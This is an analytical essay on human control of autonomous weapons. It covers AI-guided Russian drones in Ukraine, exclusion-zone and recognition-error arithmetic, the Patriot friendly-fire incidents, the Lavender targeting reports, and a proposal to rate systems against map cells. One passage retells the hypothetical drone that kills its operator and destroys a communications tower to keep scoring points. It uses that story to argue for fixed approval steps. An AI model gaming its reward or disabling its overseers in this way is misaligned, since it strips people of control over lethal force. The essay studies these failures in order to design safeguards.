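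Accounts of Ukraine's policy on such weapons differ. Small Wars Journal says the country prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people. The narrower ban fits better with the defence ministry's open purchases of drones that fly their own final approach. Officials at the embassy event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

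In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that AI in one new system "independently identifies and selects targets" such as aircraft and air defences, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's AI-powered mother drone sees first combat use, minister says*. But CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI mostly improved single functions, such as navigation or tracking. It also found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes it difficult to say what a ban covers.

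### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a large city near the front. The regional governor first reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, according to Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

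Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that AI had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings, which come from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The weapon was a Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone that normally has a human pilot. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal.

On the investigators' account, people and software divided the decisions as follows:

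| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which petrol station to attack | Operators, before launch |
| The course to fly | Operators, who loaded terrain images for the drone to follow |
| What kinds of object count as targets | Developers, through training; propane tanks were one kind |
| Which object to hit, and how to approach it | Software, in flight |

The drone did not reach the tanks. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a nearby building, and Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says it hit a wall and exploded.

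The software probably didn't make a recognition error. It may have identified the propane tanks correctly and then flown badly. The operators put civilians in danger by choosing to attack a petrol station in a city in the afternoon, and a perfect hit on the propane might have killed more people. That choice was probably not isolated. ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026) describes two more attacks on petrol stations that summer, though it doesn't say whether those drones were autonomous.

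A fixed zone could hardly have helped, because the operators wanted the drone to go there. Even a cooperative attacker would have trouble preventing this kind of failure. A filter that checked only the aim point would have allowed a strike on the tanks without accounting for the wall. A one-way attack drone can explode anywhere along its route, so the filter has to treat every point on it as a possible impact point until the fuze is armed. Late arming would help over most of a city, but not against a building right beside the target.

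### What the wreckage showed

The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could steer the drone by radio or call it back, but it doesn't show what the software decided. Ukrainian investigators also found a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small robotics computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was not encrypted, so they could view the terrain images and read the code. According to Meduza, the code showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

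The code is the main evidence that the drone selected targets autonomously, since the same computer could have been used only for navigation. Outsiders know the code only from Ukrainian experts' descriptions. Officials showed the newspaper's reporters two other Molniyas with the same equipment, but the article has no picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had confirmed the type of chip. Nvidia later confirmed that the newspaper's photographs showed Jetson Orins, The Insider reports. More wreckage may be hard to obtain, because Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a separate circuit that detonates an intercepted drone when somebody opens its top cover.

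Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned of mass use of these drones in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), he says the drones have no satellite navigation and usually run YOLOv5, a freely available program for recognising objects in images. They navigate to a set point by comparing the camera view with stored images, then look for a target.

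Navigating by matching pictures of the ground weakens any geographic limit, because a boundary check would be only as accurate as the match, and snow or bomb damage can change how the ground looks. Removing the antenna protects the drone from jamming, but it also prevents anyone from sending it a new exclusion zone or an order to stop.

### Whether it was autonomous, and whether it was the first

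The drone that headlines called "fully autonomous" may not have been autonomous under the US definitions. The tanks at one named petrol station might count as a specific group of targets that an operator had selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. If it would have attacked any similar tank it came across on the way, it was autonomous, but the published accounts don't establish whether it would have.

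Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using an autonomous system. Earlier reports described harm from the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence says attacks without an operator. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to attacks on crowds at a market. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says Russia has kept developing the V2U in combat "despite resulting civilian casualties".

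Experts disagree about how much a human controls the V2U. CSIS relies on Ukrainian analysts who found no parts for operator control in the drones they examined. But Cranny-Evans wrote in *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) that an operator could also guide one to its target remotely, and that nobody outside Russia knew what it had been trained to attack. Without that information, it's impossible to tell whether the software mistook a market for something else or a person sent the drone there.

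### Permitted areas and exclusion zones

Everything outside a permitted area is an exclusion zone, so a filter can enforce either one with the same check. But a weapon limited only by exclusion zones may attack a clinic that planners overlooked, while a permitted area protects an overlooked clinic unless it lies inside. A permitted area is therefore the safer default, and planners can cut exclusion zones out of it for the clinics they know about.

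Neither kind of boundary determines whether an object inside the permitted area is lawful to attack. That still depends on target recognition and on how many civilians are exposed to its errors.

### How people crossing a boundary change the odds

Suppose a district has 1,000 civilian vehicles and 50 military ones, and a swarm of drones attacks whatever its software labels as military. The software gives that label to 1% of the civilian vehicles and 80% of the military ones (both rates are invented for this example). The drones then attack 10 civilian vehicles and 40 military ones, so 20% of the attacks are wrongful.

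Now planners add an exclusion zone that covers 600 of the civilian vehicles and 10 of the military ones.

| Situation | Civilian vehicles outside the zone | Military vehicles outside the zone | Wrongful attacks | All attacks | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No zone | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Zone in place | 400 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 11% |
| 400 civilian vehicles then leave the zone | 800 | 40 | 8 | 40 | 20% |
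| Instead, 30 military vehicles enter the zone | 400 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 33% |

The zone works perfectly in every row that has one, since the drones attack nothing inside it. But the wrongful share returns to 20% once the civilians drive out. With $C$ civilian and $M$ military vehicles exposed, a false recognition rate $f$ and a correct recognition rate $h$, the share is

$$\frac{fC}{fC+hM},$$

which depends on the ratio of $C$ to $M$. There were 20 civilian vehicles for every military one before anyone drew the zone, and there are 20 again after the 400 leave.

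In the third row, the zone still reduces the number of vehicles wrongly attacked from 10 to 8. In the last row, the enemy knows where the zone is and parks inside it. The number of wrongful attacks stays at 4, but their share of all attacks triples. Commanders need both the count, to measure harm, and the share, to judge how far to trust the next attack.

The table assumes that the software judges each vehicle once. A circling drone may look ten times and attack at the first positive result. If the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly attacking a given civilian vehicle would rise to

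$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 9.6\%.$$

Without a zone, the drones would attack about 96 civilian vehicles and nearly all 50 military ones, so roughly two thirds of the attacks would be wrongful. Designers can require a drone to identify a vehicle as military several times before attacking, but real errors are not independent. A van that looks like an army truck from above keeps looking like one, so repeated checks don't protect it.

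Civilians fetching water, going to work or fleeing shelling may cross a boundary without knowing it exists. They also use the same roads as soldiers. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* cites figures from a medical facility near Pokrovsk, where attacks by small piloted drones along highways caused 70% of the injuries among soldiers and civilians. So many vehicles came under attack on one road that Ukrainian soldiers carried supplies on foot. A learned recogniser used on that road would have to distinguish soldiers carrying supplies from residents carrying bags.

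### Recognition error in combat

Neither army appears to have published how often its drones mistake other objects for targets in combat. The public evidence consists of individual incidents and tests that measured something else.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. No injuries were reported. A rule that checks the target only at lock-on would miss this kind of error, because the munition swerved after locking on. The institute reported in 2025 that both armies had struggled to bring machine learning to the front and had turned to drones guided through optical fibre instead.

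Apparent successes of autonomous targeting need checking. Russian Lancet drones reportedly hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, but technical specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the final manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's than an autonomous system's.

In 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry tested automatic guidance from seven companies against a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* says each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire the vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Passing required two hits in three attempts, and six companies passed.

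That isn't a demanding standard. If the attempts are independent, a system that hits with probability $p$ passes with probability

$$3p^2-2p^3,$$

so one that hits half the time also passes half the time. More importantly, the test measured hits on a military vehicle, which bear on $h$. The ministry describes no civilian vehicles on the range, so the results say nothing about $f$. To show with 95% confidence that the software mislabels at most 1% of civilian vehicles, testers would need 299 varied ones in a row without a mistake.

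The ministry says a person still decides on each strike, so a low $f$ matters less for these drones than it would for a swarm like the one near Bakhmut. Ukraine's training data is unusually rich, with more than two million hours of drone footage and millions of labelled military objects, according to Smith. That should help drones find tanks, but it helps them avoid attacking tractors only if the data also contains plenty of tractors.

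### The case for empty ground

Supporters of area limits can accept this and reply that the arithmetic depends on civilians being present. If $C=0$, the wrongful share for vehicles is zero, however bad $f$ is. Smith notes that a commander can more easily assume that anyone moving is hostile on a depopulated strip of front line than in a city, and that the law doesn't explicitly require a person to make every final targeting decision. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece prompted by the Zaporizhzhia strike, likewise holds that autonomous weapons can be lawful if their users direct them only at military objectives.

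This seems mostly right for vehicles on ground that is actually empty. The two Ukrainian cases illustrate it, since the known victims were soldiers and a truck in one and civilians at a petrol station in the other. But the judgment that an area is empty relies on intelligence that goes out of date. Some residents of front-line towns refuse to leave, volunteers drive in to evacuate them, and an ambulance may come for the wounded.

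Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that choices made before launch are not enough. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Once a drone flies without a link, nobody can check what it saw, even afterwards. International criminal law generally requires intent, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon kills unforeseeably during such a flight.

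That gap is real, but Zaporizhzhia is a poor example of it because a person chose a petrol station in a city, and a court could judge that choice without knowing anything about neural networks. The gap is wider when the choice of area was reasonable but the software attacked an ambulance inside it.

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and establishing which person or object is the target. A commander can do much of the first three before launch, for instance by confirming that armoured vehicles in a certain valley belong to the enemy. The last part has to wait until the weapon finds something, so area limits leave it undone. The Red Cross suggests that operators must complete the whole duty before launch. If both are right, no one can lawfully use a weapon that searches for its own targets.

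### The wounded and the surrendering

Even an area that contains only soldiers can include people who may not be attacked. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or who is unable to fight because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. The law also protects military medics. A soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds and without moving, so a boundary on a map can't be used to tell who has become protected.

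Better recognition of soldiers doesn't protect the wounded, because the software recognises them as soldiers too. Suppose 50 soldiers are in the area and 5 of them are too badly wounded to fight. Software that recognises 80% of soldiers, wounded or not, attacks 40 people, 4 of them wounded. Software that recognises every soldier attacks all 50, including the 5 wounded. In both cases 10% of the attacks are wrongful, but the better software attacks one more wounded person.

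A swarm makes this worse because the first drones to strike leave survivors who can't run for cover, and the later drones are still searching the same ground.

Defenders of these weapons can answer that artillery has never spared the wounded either. The law allows a battery to shell an occupied trench, even though a shell can't recognise a raised hand. The comparison is fair for a drone that attacks an armoured vehicle but weaker for one that attacks people. A battery aims at a position that fighters hold, whereas the drone selects an individual, who may be wounded.

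A soldier can surrender to a drone if its crew can see him over a video link. In May 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The crew saw him on their screen, dropped him a note and led him to Ukrainian lines. The ten drones launched near there a year later sent no video, so no operator would have seen a soldier who raised his hands to one of them.

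Engineers could add a veto that aborts an attack when the software detects a surrender, as Galliott and Scholz proposed for strikes ordered by people. But troops would learn to fake surrender, and a commander who lost drones to fake surrenders would be tempted to switch the veto off. Limiting the drones to armoured vehicles would be simpler and avoid most attacks on surrendering troops, although a crew climbing out of a burning vehicle can also surrender.

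## Human approval as a fixed rule: Patriot, Lavender and a proposal to move judgment to the map

An operator watching a video link can spare a soldier who raises his hands. Armed forces can require someone to look by setting a human approval point, where the weapon has to wait for a person to agree. Engineers can enforce an approval point the same way as a no-fire area, with a fixed component between the learned policy and the trigger.

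If a weapon can fire only after valid human approval, no learned policy can attack without it, however the policy was trained, but this doesn't guarantee that the approval is sound.

### Losing points and waiting for a yes

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that killed its operator. News outlets reported this as a real simulation, but Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run. In the story, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes refused permission, which made it lose points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers also deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

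The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, but it illustrates the difference between a penalty and a required step. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator refuses three times in ten. A drone that obeys averages 7 points per site. A drone that silences the operator averages 10, minus any penalty its trainers attached to the method it used, so the trainers have to think of every method in advance.

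Suppose the warhead arms only when the operator sends a signed code for that target. A drone that destroys the tower receives no codes and scores nothing, so training gives it no incentive to attack the tower. The warhead stays unarmed if communication fails, whereas the drone in the colonel's story could attack whenever it received no refusal.

Even if code requires human approval, training that rewards approved strikes can favour proposals that look convincing to the operator over proposals that are correct.

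### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

In semi-automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked with the system for more than 35 years. Patriot recognised threats using rules that people had programmed, rather than criteria learned from data.

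On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles covered many types from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them.

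Another check should have caught the mistake. Military aircraft carry a transponder that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio challenge. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Nobody had loaded the Patriot battery with the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and the battery had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone. The crew still made the decision to launch the missile, and their rules of engagement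 allowed it. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Hawley says commanders then added a fixed step by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that even in automatic mode nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look and returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

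US Central Command gave a different account, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, each grew more confident because of the others' reports, and the command centre ordered the launch.

If Hawley is right, the officer gave an approval without realising it. A control labelled "fire at this track" would have made that mistake much less likely. If Central Command is right, three groups agreed on the target, but they had influenced one another. Three independent reviewers who each miss one error in 20 would together miss only one in 8,000. If the second and third follow the first, the three together still miss one in 20.

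### Why the crews trusted the software

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. The board found that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a conflict with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

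Hawley counts the two aircraft among 11 engagements, so 18% of the engagements were against friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 sorties. Software can therefore be right about almost every aircraft it tracks and still be wrong about nearly one in five of the objects that crews shoot at. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know the error rate among engagements, but after months of uneventful tracking it has learned to expect the much lower rate across all tracked aircraft.

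Long quiet shifts also make it hard to stay alert. After the shootdowns, the general in charge at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. US policy required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and in his experience officials were satisfied with little more than a "warm body" at the console.

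Experiments support this one expert's experience. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and did worse at monitoring than participants without it. Some also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always right. More recently, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security identification task. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course for operators could therefore make over-reliance worse.

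The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, as well as safe return corridors that would protect aircraft based on their location even when a transponder failed. The British inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, but that whoever wrote them had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. Patriot hit no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but it didn't launch at anything else either. Hawley says it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because there is often too little time to ask permission before one lands.

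Newer equipment has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. A Department of Defense summary attributes the incident to poor integrated training and a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members willing to challenge an error) on the ship.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) describes an approval rule applied to a learned system, drawing on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender was trained on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for similar characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone rated above a threshold became a potential target, and at the peak there were 37,000 potential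 targets.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the system. An officer still had to approve the target before the army bombed a suspected junior militant's house, but the officers said the only required identity check was whether the target was a man. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target and described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

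Such a check can catch very few errors. The people Lavender flagged by mistake included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. Suppose 10 of every 100 targets are wrong and two of those 10 are women. The check removes the two women, which leaves 8 errors in 98 targets and lowers the error rate from 10% to about 8%.

The 10% figure also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. If 90% of 1,000 targets are correct and a lower threshold adds another 1,000, of which 60% are correct, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 25%. The officers' instructions would be the same, and their screens might not show the change.

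The officers also described a fixed limit on expected civilian deaths, of 15 or 20 for each junior militant. The army authorized more than 100 for some senior commanders. A computer can enforce such a limit exactly, but only on an estimate of how many civilians are present. Israel Hayom (2024), summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the army had replaced detailed surveillance with statistical models based on mobile phone use. A limit per strike also doesn't cap total deaths, so a thousand strikes with a limit of 20 each could kill 20,000 civilians.

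### The military's denial and the later evidence

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the supposed system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must independently verify each target, and that officers assess the expected civilian harm for each target individually.

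The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an Israeli intelligence officer who headed a data science and AI centre. +972 Magazine obtained footage of the lecture, in which the officer described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said Israel had used it in Gaza in May 2021. The officer also stressed that people make the final decisions.

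Later reporting supports the claim about civilian deaths. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each air strike. The New York Times had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. According to The Forward, the army told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but still followed the law.

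The 20-second checks and the 10% error rate have less support outside +972 Magazine's own sources. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy, but says outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems. The officers and the military both say a person had to approve each target, so that rule alone doesn't show whether analysts investigated anyone or only listened for a male voice.

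### What an approval is worth

An approval improves the choice of targets only if the person rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong ones that the person rejects, and $u$ the share of right ones that the person rejects. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d)+(1-e)(1-u)}.$$

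With $e=10\%$, an officer who rejects half of all recommendations at random cuts the number of attacks in half, but 10% of the remaining targets are still wrong. An officer who rejects half of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones lowers the error rate to 5.5%. This requires information that helps tell wrong recommendations from right ones, such as live video or a second intelligence source.

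A minimum decision time does not by itself ensure careful human judgment. To prevent rubber-stamping, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for time-critical defences. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and B. had 20 seconds, so both would have easily met that standard.

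Armed forces could measure $d$ directly by putting known wrong targets into exercises and counting how many the approving officers reject. Airport security systems do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. Measuring $d$ would be a much better test of human control than checking that officers spend a minimum number of seconds on each target.

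### Carey's proposal to rate systems and map cells

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, August 2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argues that human approval of each attack has already failed as the main safeguard. Approval requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and he argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Jamming routinely cuts the link, so an operator's part often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres before impact. Where links survive, operators report having more attacks to approve than they can meaningfully review. Carey says that approving a machine's choice within seconds often only makes the machine's judgment look like a human's.

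Carey would move the human decision to before launch, when commanders still have time to think. Commanders of warships with the Aegis air-defence system already do part of this. They select a set of rules for each expected threat, and the system acts within those rules, instead of the commander approving every interception. This works less well for a drone that may fly over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty field in one flight. Rules strict enough for the village would remove most of the drone's usefulness over the field, and changing them in flight would need the missing communications link.

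The proposal therefore ties the rules to areas on the map. Testers certify each system with a rating for each operating mode. Commanders divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each, and set a limit on autonomy that expires at a stated time. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a drone rated for a certain class of target may attack on its own until the limit expires. In a cell with a hospital, only a system with a higher rating may do so, and other systems need direct human control. When the limit expires or the drone crosses a cell boundary, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation.

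A simple check can enforce this. Let $r$ be the system's certified rating and $q(c,t)$ the rating that cell $c$ demands at time $t$. The drone may attack on its own only if

$$r \ge \max_{c\in B} q(c,t),$$

where $B$ contains every cell that the drone might be in, given its position error, and every cell that its weapon might affect. As that error grows through navigation drift, $B$ takes in more cells and the strictest of them governs.

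The comparison uses a clock, a map and a position estimate, so it can run without a radio or any learned component. A no-fire area is then a cell that no rating is high enough to open. The comparison still depends on the learned policy through $r$, because a rating is a prediction of how that policy will behave.

Carey's best argument is about responsibility. Every cell would have a named author, a rating, a start time and an expiry. After a wrongful attack, investigators could ask whether the author had classified the cell correctly and whether the system had met the requirements for its certificate. That would be an improvement on a drone whose decisions nobody recorded.

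### Who classifies the cells, and how often

Carey admits that the hardest part is classifying the cells correctly and updating them as the fighting shifts. That could take an enormous amount of work. Carey cites a Ukrainian commander's description of a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front, so the zone along 100 kilometres of front would cover about 5,000 square kilometres. The staffing figures below assume a new classification every two hours.

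| Size of each cell | Number of cells | Classifications per day | Staff needed at 5 minutes each | Staff needed at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 metres square | 20,000 | 240,000 | 2,500 | 167 |
| 5 kilometres square | 200 | 2,400 | 25 | 2 |

Staff here means people working eight-hour shifts. With small cells, a headquarters would probably have software draft the map and officers approve it. Carey welcomes machine-drafted maps as long as people make the final decisions, and argues that staff can choose cells large enough to allow careful review. But an officer who approves a cell every 20 seconds has the same problem as B., and each mistake opens a whole cell to attack.

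Large cells need far fewer people, but a 5-kilometre cell may contain both a village and several square kilometres of empty fields. Rating the whole cell as a village would remove most of the freedom the proposal was meant to give the drone, while rating it as empty fields would leave the village unprotected.

Classifications also go out of date. At the rate of unexpected arrivals used earlier, 0.05 per square kilometre per hour, the classification of a single small cell still has a 97.5% chance of being correct after two hours. But across all 20,000 cells, nearly 500 would contain someone unexpected by then. Renewing the map every 15 minutes would reduce that to about 60 by the end of each interval, but would require eight times as many classifications.

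The age of a classification is measured from the last observation of the ground, not from when a commander signed the order. If the latest image was an hour old at signing, the information is three hours old by the end of a two-hour window.

Carey rejects changing a drone's rules in flight because jamming may block the message, but it could also block a message correcting a bad cell. If ambulances enter an active cell ten minutes after launch, headquarters may know about them and be unable to tell the drone. A short window limits how long that error can last, and most small attack drones fly only briefly. The problem would be much worse for a drone that can circle for six hours.

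### What a certificate for a learned system would have to show

The certificate should give separate rates for recognising the intended targets and for mistaking civilians for them, because a single rating such as "90% accurate" would be nearly useless for this purpose. As in the earlier example of a drone swarm, a system with a false recognition rate $f$ wrongly attacks about $fC$ of the $C$ civilian vehicles in a cell if it judges each one once. With $f=0.1\%$, that is about 0.2 vehicles in a cell with 200 and 0.002 in a cell with two. Testers can estimate $f$, and intelligence staff can estimate $C$. Carey gives no error rates for the ratings, so a commander would still have to decide what result is acceptable.

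To show with 95% confidence that $f$ is at most 0.1%, testers need 2,995 varied civilian vehicles in a row without a mistake. Repeated pictures of the same van would not count as separate tests. The result covers only the conditions tested, so the same assurance for each of summer, snow, night, smoke and heavy rain would take nearly 15,000 vehicles.

The certificate also has to name the exact version of the software, the sensors and the threshold at which the system attacks. If officers can lower the threshold on a day with few targets, as B. described with Lavender, the certified error rate no longer applies. Retraining can change the error rate too, so it should suspend the rating until testers have repeated the tests. This would be a heavy burden for an army that retrains its drones every week.

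An enemy will look for objects and paint schemes that the tests left out. Random testing can't measure this risk, because the enemy chooses the failures. Certifiers would need a separate team that tries to fool the system, and a rating that expires quickly once the system is in combat. Even then, the certificate would only make a low error rate likely. Carey concedes that ratings don't guarantee safety, which is a good reason not to let even a highly rated drone choose its own targets beside a hospital.

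### The case for approving each attack

Many governments still want a person to decide. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in a 2023 UN debate that human control was the priority for many delegations, but said Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

Defenders of approval can answer each of Carey's reasons. A weapon that loses its link can abort, and Carey agrees that nobody can jam the link to a drone guided through optical fibre. Lack of attention is partly a staffing choice. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used AI to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. If 20 reviewers had split those targets and worked around the clock, they would have had nearly half an hour for each, compared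 with about 86 seconds for a single reviewer.

The staff may still lack the knowledge to use that half hour well. In a hypothetical scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, an officer receives a target recommendation from an allied country's model at 02:47. Intelligence staff the officer has never met built the case over 16 hours. Australia's defence AI policy sets out principles for such a decision but does not yet include an operational standard. An officer in that position needs access to the evidence and must be able to refuse without having to prove the recommendation wrong.

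Carey's strongest point is the lack of time, especially in defence against missiles. Even Hawley, who criticises Patriot, accepts that people can't approve every shot when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. A drone looking for lorries, by contrast, can usually wait or leave, and the consequence is a missed lorry.

Someone who approves a strike at a late stage can also use information that didn't exist when the commander drew the map. With a live picture, they may notice an ambulance that entered the cell after launch, or a crew climbing out of a burning vehicle with their hands up. Even a mediocre approver limits the number of mistaken strikes, because one person can approve only so many strikes in an hour.

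Carey's rule lets a drone attack if the map permits it or a person approves. Requiring both would be safer, because an error in the map could not permit an attack by itself. Requiring both seems better for attacks on people, or anywhere civilians are likely to be, even though jamming will sometimes make the weapon useless. Carey's version is easier to defend for attacks on armoured vehicles, within a window of minutes, on ground that someone has recently confirmed to be empty.
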